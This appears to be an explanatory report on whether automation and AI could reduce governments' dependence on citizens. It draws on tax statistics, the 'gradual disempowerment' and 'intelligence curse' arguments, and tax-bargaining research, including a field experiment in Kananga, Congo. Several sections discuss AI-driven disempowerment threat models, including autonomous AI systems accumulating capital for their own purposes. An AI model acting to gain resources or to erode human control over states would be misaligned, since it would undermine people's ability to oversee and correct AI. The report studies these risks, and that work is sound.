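# Measuring citizens' leverage over governments as economies automate

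## Why governments need their citizens and how automation could change that

Every government needs money from the people it rules, and in the rich democracies most of it comes from taxes on what people earn and buy. It also needs most people to obey the law without being forced to, and some to work as police officers, soldiers, tax clerks and judges. A democratic government needs votes as well. These needs give citizens leverage, which is what they can make a government do because it needs something from them or because they can remove it. A ruler whose taxpayers stop paying or whose soldiers go home will struggle to govern, however wide the powers of the office.

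Several writers on artificial intelligence have asked what would happen to this leverage if machines did most of the work. A government could then raise its money from the machines' owners, and perhaps keep order with machines as well. It might need its people less even if elections, courts and constitutions stayed the same. No large economy was close to automating most work by late 2026, so evidence about where further automation would lead has to come mainly from past and present states that have needed their people less than others.

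### Dependence, accountability and responsiveness

Discussions of citizens' leverage over governments often conflate three things that researchers can measure separately. Dependence is how much a government would lose if its citizens stopped working, paying taxes, obeying or serving. Accountability is the set of rules and practices that make officials answer for their acts and let others punish or remove them. Responsiveness is how closely policy follows what citizens want.

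Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, call a government responsive if it adopts the policies that citizens signal they prefer through polls, demonstrations or votes. They call it accountable if citizens can tell whether it has served them and can keep or remove it accordingly. Elections provide much of this accountability, but courts, auditors and legislatures also make officials answer for their actions between elections. Manin and colleagues point out that a dictator can also serve the public if he knows what people want and wishes to do it, but his subjects have no way to hold him to it if he changes his mind.

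Governments' dependence on their citizens has a less settled place in this literature. Manin and colleagues list four reasons why a government might act in its people's interest. Public-spirited people may run for office, voters may pick candidates who share their interests, voters may threaten to remove officials who stray from those interests, and separate branches of government may check one another. None of these depends on a government needing its citizens' labour or taxes. Manin and colleagues also remark that the founders of representative government did not know precisely why elections would make rulers serve the public, and that nobody knows today either. The argument about automation in effect adds a fifth reason, not provided for in any constitution, which is that governments look after people partly because they need them.

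A hypothetical republic shows how the three can change independently. Of every 100 crowns its government spends, 80 come from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. It holds fair elections every four years, and parliament usually passes a law when polls show a clear majority for it. Then an automated port opens and its fees bring in half the budget, so only 40 crowns in 100 still come from wage earners. The treasury would now lose half as much as before if they all stopped work, so the government's dependence on them has halved, while elections remain fair and parliament still usually passes laws with clear majority support.

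Suppose instead that no port opens, but the ruling party lengthens its term from four years to ten and closes the audit office. Workers still fund the state, and ministers still act on the polls, perhaps because they fear a tax strike, so only accountability has fallen. Now suppose that the port stays unbuilt and the term stays at four years, but both main parties agree on a pension cut that seven in ten voters oppose. Voters remove the government that made the cut, and the next one keeps it. They can still hold a government accountable, but policy does not follow what they want.

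Each of these is measured differently. Public accounts give a rough estimate of how much money a government would lose if people stopped earning. To measure accountability, researchers rely heavily on experts' scores of elections, courts and legislatures, such as those that V-Dem, a project based in Gothenburg, collects every year. To measure responsiveness, they compare opinion polls with the policies that follow. The invented republic shows only that the three can change separately in principle. Whether a large fall in dependence would eventually reduce the other two is disputed.

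### How AI could loosen the ties

The most developed argument that automation would weaken citizens' leverage over governments is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Unlike much writing on AI risk, which imagines a sudden takeover by machines, it describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state, even though each improvement in AI is modest and each decision to use it is reasonable. The paper distinguishes explicit control over these systems, such as voting or choosing what to buy, from implicit control, which arises because the systems need people's participation to run and so tend to serve them. AI could weaken both, but implicit control is easier to overlook because nobody wrote it into law.

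Kulveit and colleagues examine how automation could make states less dependent on their citizens for taxes, security forces and the legal system. They argue that a government that relies on taxes from work gains when its people are healthy, educated and employed, and loses when they strike or leave. If AI systems produced most of the economy's output, the government could tax the firms that own or run them instead. Teaching another hundred thousand children to read would then add almost nothing to its revenue, and a general strike would cost it little.

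Rulers also depend on soldiers and police, who may refuse orders to fire on a crowd, which often includes their relatives. Every regime must therefore keep enough of them on its side. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

Citizens could lose influence over the legal system mainly because relying on AI is convenient. Politicians may turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, then to draft those laws, and eventually to explain existing law. AI systems may also carry out much of the law. Humans would remain sovereign in name, but their judgement would come to look like a source of delay or a security risk. This differs in kind from the state no longer needing citizens' taxes or military service. Citizens would lose the ability to follow and contest what the state does in their name, which is closer to a loss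 of accountability.

Citizens could lose their leverage even if no one wants them to. States compete, and one that keeps people in every post to preserve their leverage may fall behind one that does not. The argument depends heavily on this pressure, but Kulveit and colleagues discuss it only in general terms. They do not estimate how strong it is or how far behind a rich country could fall before it had to automate too.

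They want several political quantities monitored, including the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can still understand the law; the role of AI systems in legal work, policy-making and security; and the power of ordinary democratic procedures to change outcomes. They don't build an index or collect data, and some of these measures would be hard to interpret. Legislation can grow more complex for many reasons besides AI. A count of AI systems in ministries would show how widely officials use the technology, but a ministry that relies heavily on AI may still get all its money from taxpayers. Only the item about democratic procedures comes close to measuring government responsiveness, and none of the political items measures how much a government would lose if its citizens withdrew their work or their money.

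### The intelligence curse and Garfinkel's earlier argument

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, argues that powerful actors, mainly states and companies, care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, through votes or a credible threat of revolt. The essays argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would remove the first reason. Schools, roads, reliable courts and a safety net pay for themselves today because they make people more productive. Once people's productivity no longer matters, Drago and Laine expect this spending to disappear.

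This argument is based on rentier states, which live mainly on income from an asset such as oil. It also applies to jobs that people prefer a human to do, which are commonly expected to survive. Most parents would probably still want a human teacher, but on this argument nobody with money would have a reason to fund the school.

Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' government accounts come to resemble those of resource states. Oil brings Norway about 30% of its state revenue and Saudi Arabia about 75%. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. This measure is useful because anyone can check it, but it is crude. A tax on the profits of a company with 50,000 staff still depends on their work, so corporate taxes could double as a share of revenue without the state needing its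 people any less, as long as the companies still needed them.

Drago and Laine grant that cultures and institutions have a great deal of inertia, but they argue that incentives win in the long run. One of their examples comes from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could carry bronze weapons, and power became concentrated in that elite. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantry armies, and power spread out again. McInnes and colleagues conclude that states cannot freely choose their form of society, because rivals punish the uncompetitive ones. The example supports the claim that technology shapes who holds power, but it gives little idea of how quickly automation could do so. Shifts of this kind took generations, and a change that takes two centuries leaves far more room for a political response than one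 that takes fifteen years.

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, had drawn a similar worry from the history of democracy. Dictatorship was the normal form of state for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for about two hundred. He explains the change using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that elites give way to democracy when they fear its policies less or fear revolt more. Industrialisation made elites fear democratic policies less because a factory, unlike a landed estate, is worth little when a mob divides it up, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gained from an educated workforce, which offset more of the cost of tax-funded schools for them than for landlords. Industrialisation made elites fear revolt more because workers gathered in cities, where they could organise, and states came to rely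 on mass armies of conscripts who could refuse to serve.

Full automation would undo much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and machines might put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from majority rule. Most people would live on welfare payments, wealth would have no visible connection to merit, and redistribution would no longer disrupt production, so voters might well demand a great deal of it. Garfinkel put the chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live under democracy in a thousand years at 80%, assuming people still exist and largely govern themselves. He later lowered it to 65% and called the figure mostly made up. His estimate rests mostly on the long historical record, and he says the economic explanation may be wrong.

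The two arguments share a premise but predict different outcomes. Drago and Laine predict neglect, in which the state stops investing in people because it gets nothing back. Garfinkel predicts conflict, in which elites turn against democracy because a population without work would vote to redistribute their money. On his account, the fall in dependence damages accountability because elections end. Drago and Laine are mainly concerned with policy and living standards, which could get worse while elections continue, and they think democracy is probably necessary for any escape. They also write about the next few years or decades, while Garfinkel writes about centuries. Evidence that dictators with oil money keep their people comfortable would count against Drago and Laine's argument but have little effect on Garfinkel's.

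### Whether votes and courts hold on their own

One objection is that the right to vote does not depend on having a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute money to people who lose their jobs. Retired people's votes already count as much as workers' votes, and parties compete for them. If most people lost their wages, they could still elect a government that taxed the owners of the machines and paid everyone else an income. Drago and Laine themselves cite Norway as a country that had stable democratic institutions before it found oil and has shared the proceeds widely.

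The difference between founding a democracy and keeping one strengthens this reply. Elites may have needed a strong push to concede the vote. Once they have conceded it, parties, armies, courts and habits grow up around democracy, and a would-be dictator has to overcome all of them. When a reader raised this point, Garfinkel accepted that such stickiness might matter, but he doubted that it could last for centuries after the conditions that produced democracy had gone.

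Defenders of the gloomier view can answer that rights depend on people to enforce them. A court ruling binds a minister because clerks, officials and police act on it, and because enough of them would refuse if told to ignore it. If AI systems did those jobs, the ruling would take effect only as far as the people controlling the systems allowed. But Garfinkel notes that automated vote-counting and law enforcement might protect democratic institutions from later meddling, just as they might protect a dictatorship. The outcome would then depend largely on who set up the systems and what rules governed them at the time.

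Another criticism accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labour has no value, but disputes the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that power would go to a small group of capital owners, executives and officials, because people with formal power over the state would keep it as long as their AI systems did what they wanted. This is a serious objection to that claim, but ordinary citizens would lose their leverage whether the government answered to a few dozen people or to nobody.

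The critic also doubts that the problem needs attention now, because people would notice a gradual loss of leverage as it happened and could respond then with better knowledge and with AI systems that represented their political interests. By contrast, *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process), recommends passing such taxes before governments lose their reason to care. Waiting makes sense only if people would notice the loss while they still had the leverage to reverse it. The loss is much harder to notice than a coup if a government holds its elections on time but heeds them slightly less each decade, and a measure built to detect coups and stolen elections might miss it.

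This argument is still a conjecture. Nobody can test it directly, because no state has yet done without its people's work, but researchers can test most of its parts on existing states. If it is right, a large share of public revenue should disappear when people stop earning, and taxpayers should get something in return for paying. Governments with oil money should be less accountable to their citizens than similar governments without it. Voters should have less power to remove a government that needs them less, and soldiers and police refusing orders should decide the outcome of at least some uprisings. Researchers have gathered evidence on each of these claims, usually for reasons unrelated to AI, with mixed results.

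## How much government revenue depends on people working

The claim about money is the easiest to check, because finance ministries publish how much they collect from each tax. In 2023, the average OECD country got 25.5% of its tax revenue from social security contributions and 23.7% from personal income tax, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Another 20.5% came from value added tax (VAT), which businesses charge on what they sell, and 10.8% from other taxes on consumption, such as fuel and alcohol duties. Corporate tax made up 11.9%, property taxes 5.1%, and a few small taxes the rest.

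### Building the measure

Employers and employees pay most social contributions as a percentage of wages, so nearly all of that 25.5% depends on work. Income tax is harder to classify because people also pay it on dividends, rent, pensions and the profits of their own businesses. Twenty-nine member countries gave the OECD estimates of how much income tax comes from each source (OECD 2025). The most common method in Europe uses a sample of tax returns to simulate how much of each person's bill comes from each kind of income, after allowances. Some countries instead start with the tax that employers withhold from pay and correct it for pensions and year-end adjustments.

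On average, income tax raised 8.6% of GDP in these countries. Wages accounted for 6.0 points of this (about 70%), pensions and benefits for 1.2, self-employment for 0.9, and income from capital, such as dividends and rent, for 0.5. The figure for capital is small partly because of how countries organise their taxes. In Belgium, most income from capital does not go through the personal income tax, and the Netherlands records a negative amount because of its deductions for mortgage interest.

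VAT and duties belong in the measure too, since workers pay them out of their wages. A formula that includes them is:

Labour-linked share = (S + w × I + c × C) ÷ (T + N)

Here S is social contributions, I is personal income tax, and w is the part of I that falls on wages. C is consumption taxes, and c is the part of consumer spending that people pay for out of wages. T is all taxes, and N is government income from other sources. The OECD's tax statistics include all of these except c and N.

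With both of those at zero, the average country's labour-linked share is 25.5 + 0.70 × 23.7, or about 42% of tax revenue. Counting the self-employed would add about 2.5 percentage points, though that category mixes earnings from work with business profits. Separate payroll taxes would add about another 1.5 points, but the formula leaves them out because the OECD's country table merges them with other small taxes.

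Labour's share of national income is a rough stand-in for c. In the United States it was 57% in 2023, according to *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (Long, 2026), an article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. At that value, consumption taxes add 18 points and the labour-linked share of revenue rises to about 60%. If people paid for everything they bought out of wages, the labour-linked share would reach 73%. The true value of c could be higher or lower than 57%. Workers tend to spend more of their income than shareholders do, which raises c. Pensioners' spending lowers it, although much of their income comes from contributions that current workers pay. The invented republic of the previous section drew 80 crowns in every 100 from wage earners, so it depended on them more than a typical rich country does.

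Countries vary widely around the average, as the Slovak Republic and Chile show. In the Slovak Republic, all income tax comes from wages. Chile did not supply a breakdown, so its figures assume that all of its income tax comes from wages too, which makes them upper limits.

| % of tax revenue, 2023 | OECD average | Slovak Republic | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social contributions | 25.5 | 42.6 | 5.6 |
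| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Consumption taxes | 31.3 | 34.1 | 54.2 |
| Corporate tax | 11.9 | 10.3 | 25.3 |
| Labour-linked, without consumption taxes | 42 | 53 | at most 15 |
| Labour-linked, with 57% of consumption taxes | 60 | 73 | at most 46 |

The Slovak state also collects more tax overall, 35.1% of GDP against Chile's 20.6%. Direct taxes on work therefore raise about 19% of GDP in the Slovak Republic and at most 3% in Chile. Chile's figure is low because its government chose to tax shoppers and companies, not because machines have replaced its workers. Those companies still need staff. The measure reflects tax design as much as technology, so a change within one country is better evidence of falling dependence on workers than a gap between two countries.

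### The trend so far

Recent figures show no general fall in governments' dependence on people working. Tax revenue in the average OECD country reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, and the OECD attributes the rise to labour taxes. Income tax grew as a share of GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with data for that year, and social contributions grew in 26. The OECD's *Tax revenue context* (September 2026) still uses the same edition of the statistics. In the European Union, taxes and social contributions rose from 40.2% to 40.7% of GDP in 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus tax-to-GDP ratio edges higher but remains below EU average* (2026).

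Tax rates on work are also rising. The tax wedge is the share of an employer's total labour cost that goes to the government instead of the worker, after any cash benefits. For a single worker, it averaged 35.1% across the OECD in 2025, the highest since 2018, according to the tax news service Regfollower (2026).

Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax revenue that came from wages fell in 19 of the 29 countries, and the share from capital rose in 17 of those 19. But income tax on wages grew as a share of GDP in 18 of the 29. Both happened in Australia, where income tax on wages grew by 2.1% of GDP but fell as a share of all income tax, because revenue from other kinds of income grew faster from a lower base.

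The two largest falls are poor evidence of a shift away from work. In the Netherlands the wage part dropped by 16.4 points, but half of that came in a single year, when owners of closely held companies paid themselves profits ahead of a 2024 tax reform. Czechia's fell by 18.6 points, but the OECD urges caution about its figures because of differences in how tax credits enter the data. The pattern across the other 17 countries is harder to dismiss, though it has had little effect on the total so far. Income tax and social contributions together raised 16.4% of GDP in the average country in 1990 and 17.0% in 2023, while corporate tax went from 2.4% to 3.8%. Some of that change comes from countries in Eastern Europe and Latin America joining the average, since they tend to collect little income tax and more in social contributions or corporate tax.

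Population ageing gives a rough idea of what happens to tax revenue when a country has fewer workers. *The impact of population ageing on tax revenues in OECD countries* (2026), an OECD working paper, simulates tax revenue up to 2060. According to Regfollower's summary, ageing could lower the average ratio of tax to GDP by one percentage point, and by more than two points in over ten countries. That loss is modest, but ageing makes workers scarcer, which tends to support their wages, while automation could reduce demand for them.

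### What the measure misses

The OECD counts a payment as a tax only if it is compulsory and the payer gets no proportionate benefit in return. This excludes the profits of state companies, returns on state investment funds and many payments for the right to extract oil, which the formula includes in N. If the average country raised a fifth of its government revenue from these sources, its labour-linked share would be 48% instead of 60%. For a state that relies on oil revenue, a figure based on taxes alone could greatly overstate the share.

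The formula leaves out borrowing, which lets a government keep spending after tax receipts fall. The US Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056 under current law, as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner report in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*. Lenders expect later taxpayers to repay them, so borrowing mostly postpones a government's dependence on citizens. It could still matter a good deal in a crisis, when a government needs to get through a few months of a tax strike.

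A third difficulty is that whoever sends a tax payment to the treasury often does not bear its cost. Employers remit their share of social contributions, but economists generally think that workers bear much of it through lower pay. Companies remit corporate tax (large multinationals paid 44.5% of it in 2023, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026)), but some of the cost may fall on their staff or customers. Who bears a tax matters less for leverage than for fairness, because if the jobs go, the employer's contribution stops regardless of who was bearing it.

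How people come to stop earning matters more for leverage. In a general strike, output would collapse, along with VAT, corporate tax and most other revenue. Today's governments therefore depend on workers for far more than 60% of their taxes. If machines replaced the workers, output would continue, and the money that had gone to wages would go largely to the machines' owners. The treasury would lose its labour-linked revenue but gain some tax on the extra profits. The formula estimates the loss but not the gain. Economists disagree about how large the gain would be and whether wages will fall that far at all.

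### Whether labour will fail as a tax base

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what governments should tax if machines become able to do essentially all economically valuable work. They expect wages to fail first as a tax base, and consumption possibly later.

The argument about wages uses a standard model in which labour and capital produce output together and each receives a fixed share of it, with labour's share written as s. A higher tax rate takes more from each hour's pay, but people respond by working less, and ε measures how strongly they respond. Output falls by less than hours do, because capital still contributes and because pay per hour rises as labour becomes scarcer. Revenue is highest at a tax rate of 1 ÷ (1 + εs), which raises revenue equal to a share s ÷ (1 + εs) of output.

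Suppose that ε is 0.5. When labour receives 57% of output, the revenue-maximising tax rate on wages is 78%, which raises 44% of output. If labour's share falls to 20%, that rate rises to 91% but raises only 18% of output, and at a labour share of 5% even a rate of 98% raises less than 5%. No democracy is likely to tax wages at anything like these rates, so the practical limits are lower still. Revenue falls as a share of output largely because a tax on wages can never raise more than the wages themselves. Korinek and Lockwood note that earnings, and the tax on them, could still rise in dollars if AI made the economy grow fast enough.

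Consumption taxes would keep raising revenue for longer than wage taxes because people also spend their wealth. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25% tax on purchases is equivalent to taking 20% of both. If wages vanished, the wealth part would remain. In the formula, c would fall to zero while C could stay large. They estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes.

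How much leverage VAT gives citizens depends on whose spending the state taxes. In an automated economy, some VAT would come from owners of capital, whose money the treasury would need. Some would come from people living on government payments, but their VAT would only return part of what the treasury had given them, so a state could collect a great deal of it without depending on them.

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, even consumption taxes may fail because autonomous AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes, such as adding to their capital, rather than for human consumption. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. This stage assumes that AI systems control resources for themselves, which is much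 more speculative than assuming that wages fall.

Korinek and Lockwood say that demand for human work may survive. They study heavy displacement because many experts, though not all, predict it and because it would change tax policy most. Korinek has ties to Anthropic, an AI developer that expects such AI soon. He joined an economic advisory council there in 2025 (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). In March 2026, after the paper came out, Anthropic announced that he was joining its research staff on leave from the University of Virginia, where Lockwood also works. The paper's advice does not consistently favour AI companies. It opposes taxing computing power in the first stage but supports taxing AI capital in the second.

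In the ITIF article, Long argues that the fear of a vanishing tax base is overstated. Her model of US revenue starts from a labour share of 57%, an average tax rate on labour income of 17% and average GDP growth from 2004 to 2024. Tax revenue is $4.7 trillion in the starting year and would grow to about $4.9 trillion a year later if labour's share held steady. In an economy of about $29 trillion, each one-point fall in labour's share reduces revenue by roughly $50 billion. She finds that the share would have to drop to about 52% within that year for revenue to fall below its starting level. For revenue to stay below that level, the share would have to reach 47% in the second year and about 21% in the tenth. Labour's share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

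Long's test is weak because it compares revenue in dollars rather than as a share of GDP. GDP growth of more than 4% a year must include inflation, and with that growth, revenue of $4.7 trillion in the tenth year would be about 11% of GDP instead of 17%. The government would already have had to cut services severely relative to the size of the economy. If labour's share instead drifted down to 40% over the ten years, revenue would be more than a quarter higher in dollars, and Long's test would show no erosion. But revenue would have dropped from 17% to 14% of GDP, and taxes on labour would supply 48% of it instead of 57%.

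The model also makes a simplification that works against her case. When a dollar moves from wages to profits, the model removes the tax on the wage but adds no tax on the profit, so it overstates the loss of revenue. She bases her conclusion less on the model than on history, since workers displaced by earlier machines mostly found other jobs. She also argues that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and research. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among donors of more than $10,000, and such companies would probably pay more tax if governments moved taxes from labour to capital. Anthropic therefore has ties to people on both sides of this dispute.

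The two sides disagree mainly about whether displaced workers will find new jobs. If they do, Korinek and Lockwood's model still holds, but labour's share never falls far enough for the model to matter much. If machines can also do the new jobs, the historical record that Long relies on is a poor guide, and labour's share might fall to 21%, which she says borders on implausible, and then keep falling.

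### Rich treasuries that need workers less

Dynan and colleagues model four scenarios between these extremes for the US federal budget over three decades. In the harshest, AI adds a full percentage point to annual productivity growth, many people lose their jobs permanently and all the gains go to owners of capital, whose income the government taxes at a rate more than 40% lower than income generally. Federal debt still ends up lower than in the baseline projection by 49% of GDP. Much of the improvement in their scenarios comes from assuming that spending on benefits and public services grows more slowly than the economy, which past Congresses have not allowed. Even the harshest scenario gives capital only the gains from AI, so wages are far from disappearing.

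Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, are more pessimistic about the average OECD country. Across six scenarios, tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower, and the net loss reaches 28% once governments pay to support displaced workers. Like Dynan and colleagues, they expect income to move from heavily taxed wages to lightly taxed profits, but many of those profits would go to companies abroad, where the home government cannot tax them. Some of the gains would also reach consumers as lower prices or free services, which bring in no tax. The United States is less exposed to the loss of profits abroad because it is home to many of the leading AI companies, which may explain some of the difference.

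They stress that their results are not predictions, and they offer a simulator in which readers can change the assumptions. They wrote the analysis for the Windfall Trust. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, created the trust to plan ways of sharing AI's profits widely, so the trust has an interest in showing that governments will need such plans.

Nearly all of these estimates concern whether governments will have enough money. Citizens' leverage depends on whose income provides that money, so it can fall even as public finances improve. In the harshest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, the government is in better financial shape than in the baseline projection, but all the additional income it taxes goes to owners of capital. A strike would therefore be less of a threat to it.

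## Does being taxed give citizens a say?

A government can get most of its revenue from people who work and still ignore what they want. Political scientists use the term tax bargaining for an exchange that might prevent this, in which a ruler who needs money gives taxpayers something they want in return. *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (Ross 2004) recounts the usual example, early modern Europe, where monarchs had to give up some authority to parliaments before they could raise new taxes. The American war of independence also began as a revolt against British taxes.

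The hypothesis combines four claims that people often treat as one: taxes make people pay attention to the government, people who pay attention make demands, the government meets some of those demands, and its concessions turn into lasting institutions such as an elected parliament. Any of these can fail while the others hold. Taxpayers may read the budget closely and demand nothing. They may demand a road and not get it, or the ruler may build the road but still cancel the next election.

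### Why a ruler would concede anything

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modelled a ruler who bargains with the people whose assets he hopes to tax. He may defer to their wishes on policy so that they pay more willingly. Citizens may get a better bargain if they can move their assets more easily.

In a simplified, invented example, merchants and farmers each own 1,000 crowns of taxable wealth, and the ruler taxes both groups at 20%. The merchants want a harbour, the farmers want irrigation, and each project would cost 30 crowns a year. Without the harbour, the merchants would send 400 crowns' worth of goods through foreign ports, and the ruler would collect 120 crowns from them instead of 200. The farmers cannot move their fields, but without irrigation they would hide 50 crowns' worth of grain, and the ruler would collect 190 crowns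 from them instead of 200.

| Crowns a year | Tax from merchants | Tax from farmers | Cost of projects | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 120 | 190 | 0 | 310 |
| Irrigation only | 120 | 200 | 30 | 290 |
| Harbour only | 200 | 190 | 30 | 360 |
| Both projects | 200 | 200 | 60 | 340 |

The ruler makes a concession when t × ΔB > k, where t is the tax rate, ΔB is the taxable wealth that would leave or go into hiding without the concession, and k is what the concession costs him. The harbour brings in 80 crowns of tax and irrigation brings in 10. Each costs 30, so he builds only the harbour. The number of farmers and how badly they need the water don't affect his decision.

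Bates and Lien use their model to explain which private groups gain control over policy and who bears a new tax, and they think it also helps explain both the origins and the limits of democracy. In the example, a ruler who needed another 50 crowns would probably take them from the farmers, who can hardly escape the tax, so the group with less say would pay more.

In a modern economy, owners of capital are often in the merchants' position and wage earners in the farmers'. An investor can move money abroad without leaving home, but a nurse who wants to earn her living in another country has to go there, and while she stays at home, her employer usually deducts tax from her pay. Owners of mobile capital should therefore get a better bargain than wage earners, even from a government that collects far more tax from wages. In the example, the ruler who builds the harbour collects 190 of his 390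 crowns of tax from farmers and gives them nothing. So a high labour-linked share of revenue gives workers leverage only if they can credibly threaten to stop earning.

The farmers would do better if they acted together. If they all refused to pay until the ruler built the canals, he could collect 200 crowns by spending 30. He might send soldiers instead, so the outcome would depend on how well the farmers were organised and how much using force would cost him. Strikes and elections give workers some of this collective power today. If automation moved income from wages to profits, the treasury would rely more on owners, who can often bargain individually.

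### Taxing a city for the first time

Taxpayers differ from other people in many ways, so it is hard to tell whether taxes themselves make people demand more from government. Lucy Martin and others have used laboratory games that imitate taxation, while Laura Paler and others have used surveys that remind people how much of the government's money comes from taxes. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studies people whom a real government was trying to tax, most of them for the first time.

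Kananga is a city of about a million people and the capital of a province in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015, Congo split its provinces into smaller ones, and the government in Kananga lost a territory rich in diamonds. Its revenue fell by 40%, according to the province's finance minister. The governor turned to the property tax, which the government had never tried to collect from ordinary residents. This is close to the situation the tax-bargaining hypothesis describes, in which a ruler loses income from an asset and needs money from his people instead.

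The provincial government randomly chose which neighbourhoods to tax first. In 253 of the city's 431 neighbourhoods, collectors went from door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house, asked the owner to pay on the spot and printed a receipt. About 90% of owners owed roughly $2 a year, about what the median household earned in a day. In the other 178 neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry, as before, and almost none did. Every fifth property in the city received a flier about the campaign, so a difference between the two groups should come from registering people and asking them for money, rather than just from news of the tax. Violence later kept interviewers out of one district, which left 356 neighbourhoods for the main analysis, but the excluded neighbourhoods were spread evenly between the two groups.

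The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Weigel then measured whether people in the taxed neighbourhoods tried harder to influence the government. They could attend town hall meetings where officials discussed taxes and public spending, or leave an anonymous evaluation of the provincial government in a downtown drop box, whose contents the governor saw. Either one took time and transport worth about a day's household income. The campaign raised the share of people who did at least one by about 5 percentage points, or 31%, which implies a rise from about 16% to 21%. The measurement came eight months after the tax collection on average, and the effect did not fade over that time.

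These results are good evidence that taxes can lead people to pay attention and make demands. People in the taxed neighbourhoods came to believe that the provincial government had more money, lost less of it to leakage and had a greater duty to provide public services. At the town halls, most of their comments were demands for better services or a more inclusive government in exchange for paying tax in future. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" The effect was modest, since about four in five people in the taxed neighbourhoods took neither opportunity.

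### Asking for the money or taking it

Paying the tax does not seem to explain why the campaign made people more active. Martin has suggested that people feel entitled to something once they have given up their own money, in which case owners who paid should have taken part more than owners who did not. Weigel found no such difference, even when he used the random assignment of collectors and of their bonuses to isolate the effect of paying. Instead, registered owners who had not paid were more likely to take part, which makes sense if they were bargaining, because they still had money to withhold.

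Another explanation is that the collectors' visit showed people that the government was more capable than they had thought, so demands seemed more worth making. The changes in people's beliefs support this, as does the larger effect in neighbourhoods that had seen little of the state before. But households visited several times took part no more than those visited once. Weigel concludes that bargaining explains the evidence best and that people's new view of the government probably also contributed. Bargaining cannot be the whole explanation, because some people who had already paid took part too.

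Homeowners in Kananga had some bargaining power because the government could not easily make them pay. Bates and Lien's model might suggest they would have little, since a house is one of the least mobile assets. The government could fine residents and take them to court but rarely did, although 62% of people interviewed thought a neighbour who refused to pay would definitely or very likely face a penalty. In a rich country, the tax office has pay records from employers and collects much of its income tax and social contributions before workers could refuse. With perfect enforcement, the Kananga campaign might have raised much more money and prompted fewer demands.

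This makes it harder to apply the result to countries where people have paid tax for generations. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) points out that the experiment studied people's first contact with the tax, so it cannot show whether they become less active as they get used to it. It also does not show what happens when a government stops collecting the tax. People who have paid tax for decades may keep making demands after their taxes fall, out of habit or because they have formed unions and parties. Or they may take less interest because less of their own money is at stake.

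### From demands to concessions

The experiment measured tax payments, participation and beliefs about the government. It did not measure whether officials then built or repaired more in the taxed neighbourhoods, so it does not show that the demands worked. The collectors told owners that the province would spend the money on its economic development. The government also had a financial reason to respond. Property tax brought in just under 5% of its revenue, and fewer than one owner in eight had paid, so persuading the rest to pay could have brought in several times as much.

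A ruler in that position can also try to collect the money by force or look for another source of revenue. His choice depends on the drawbacks of each option, and people's willingness to attend meetings is only one factor. The Kananga government evidently thought the campaign a success, because it kept collecting the tax door to door. It paused in 2017 after violence broke out and resumed in 2018. These decisions show that it valued the money, but not whether it met any of the residents' demands.

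A lasting say in government is a larger concession than a repaired road. Congo was formally a democracy during the experiment, but its government cancelled the elections due in 2016 and again in 2017, and many people disputed the official result of the 2018 election. Residents of Kananga told officials what they wanted in return for their taxes but could not vote those officials out. Nobody could expect a $2 tax in one city to change national politics within two years, so the lack of such a change is not evidence against the hypothesis that taxation leads to lasting institutions. Testing that hypothesis requires many countries and much longer periods.

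### Whether states that live on taxes are more democratic

Ross tested two versions of the idea that taxation leads to democracy. In the first, a government becomes more accountable as it takes a larger share of people's income. In the second, it becomes more accountable as taxes rise relative to the services people get in return. For example, if a government that collects 20 crowns from each citizen and returns services worth 20 raises both figures to 30, people pay more tax, but the price of each crown of services stays the same. If it instead keeps the tax at 20 and cuts services to 10, that price doubles, and people have more reason to complain. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Ross found support only for the second version.

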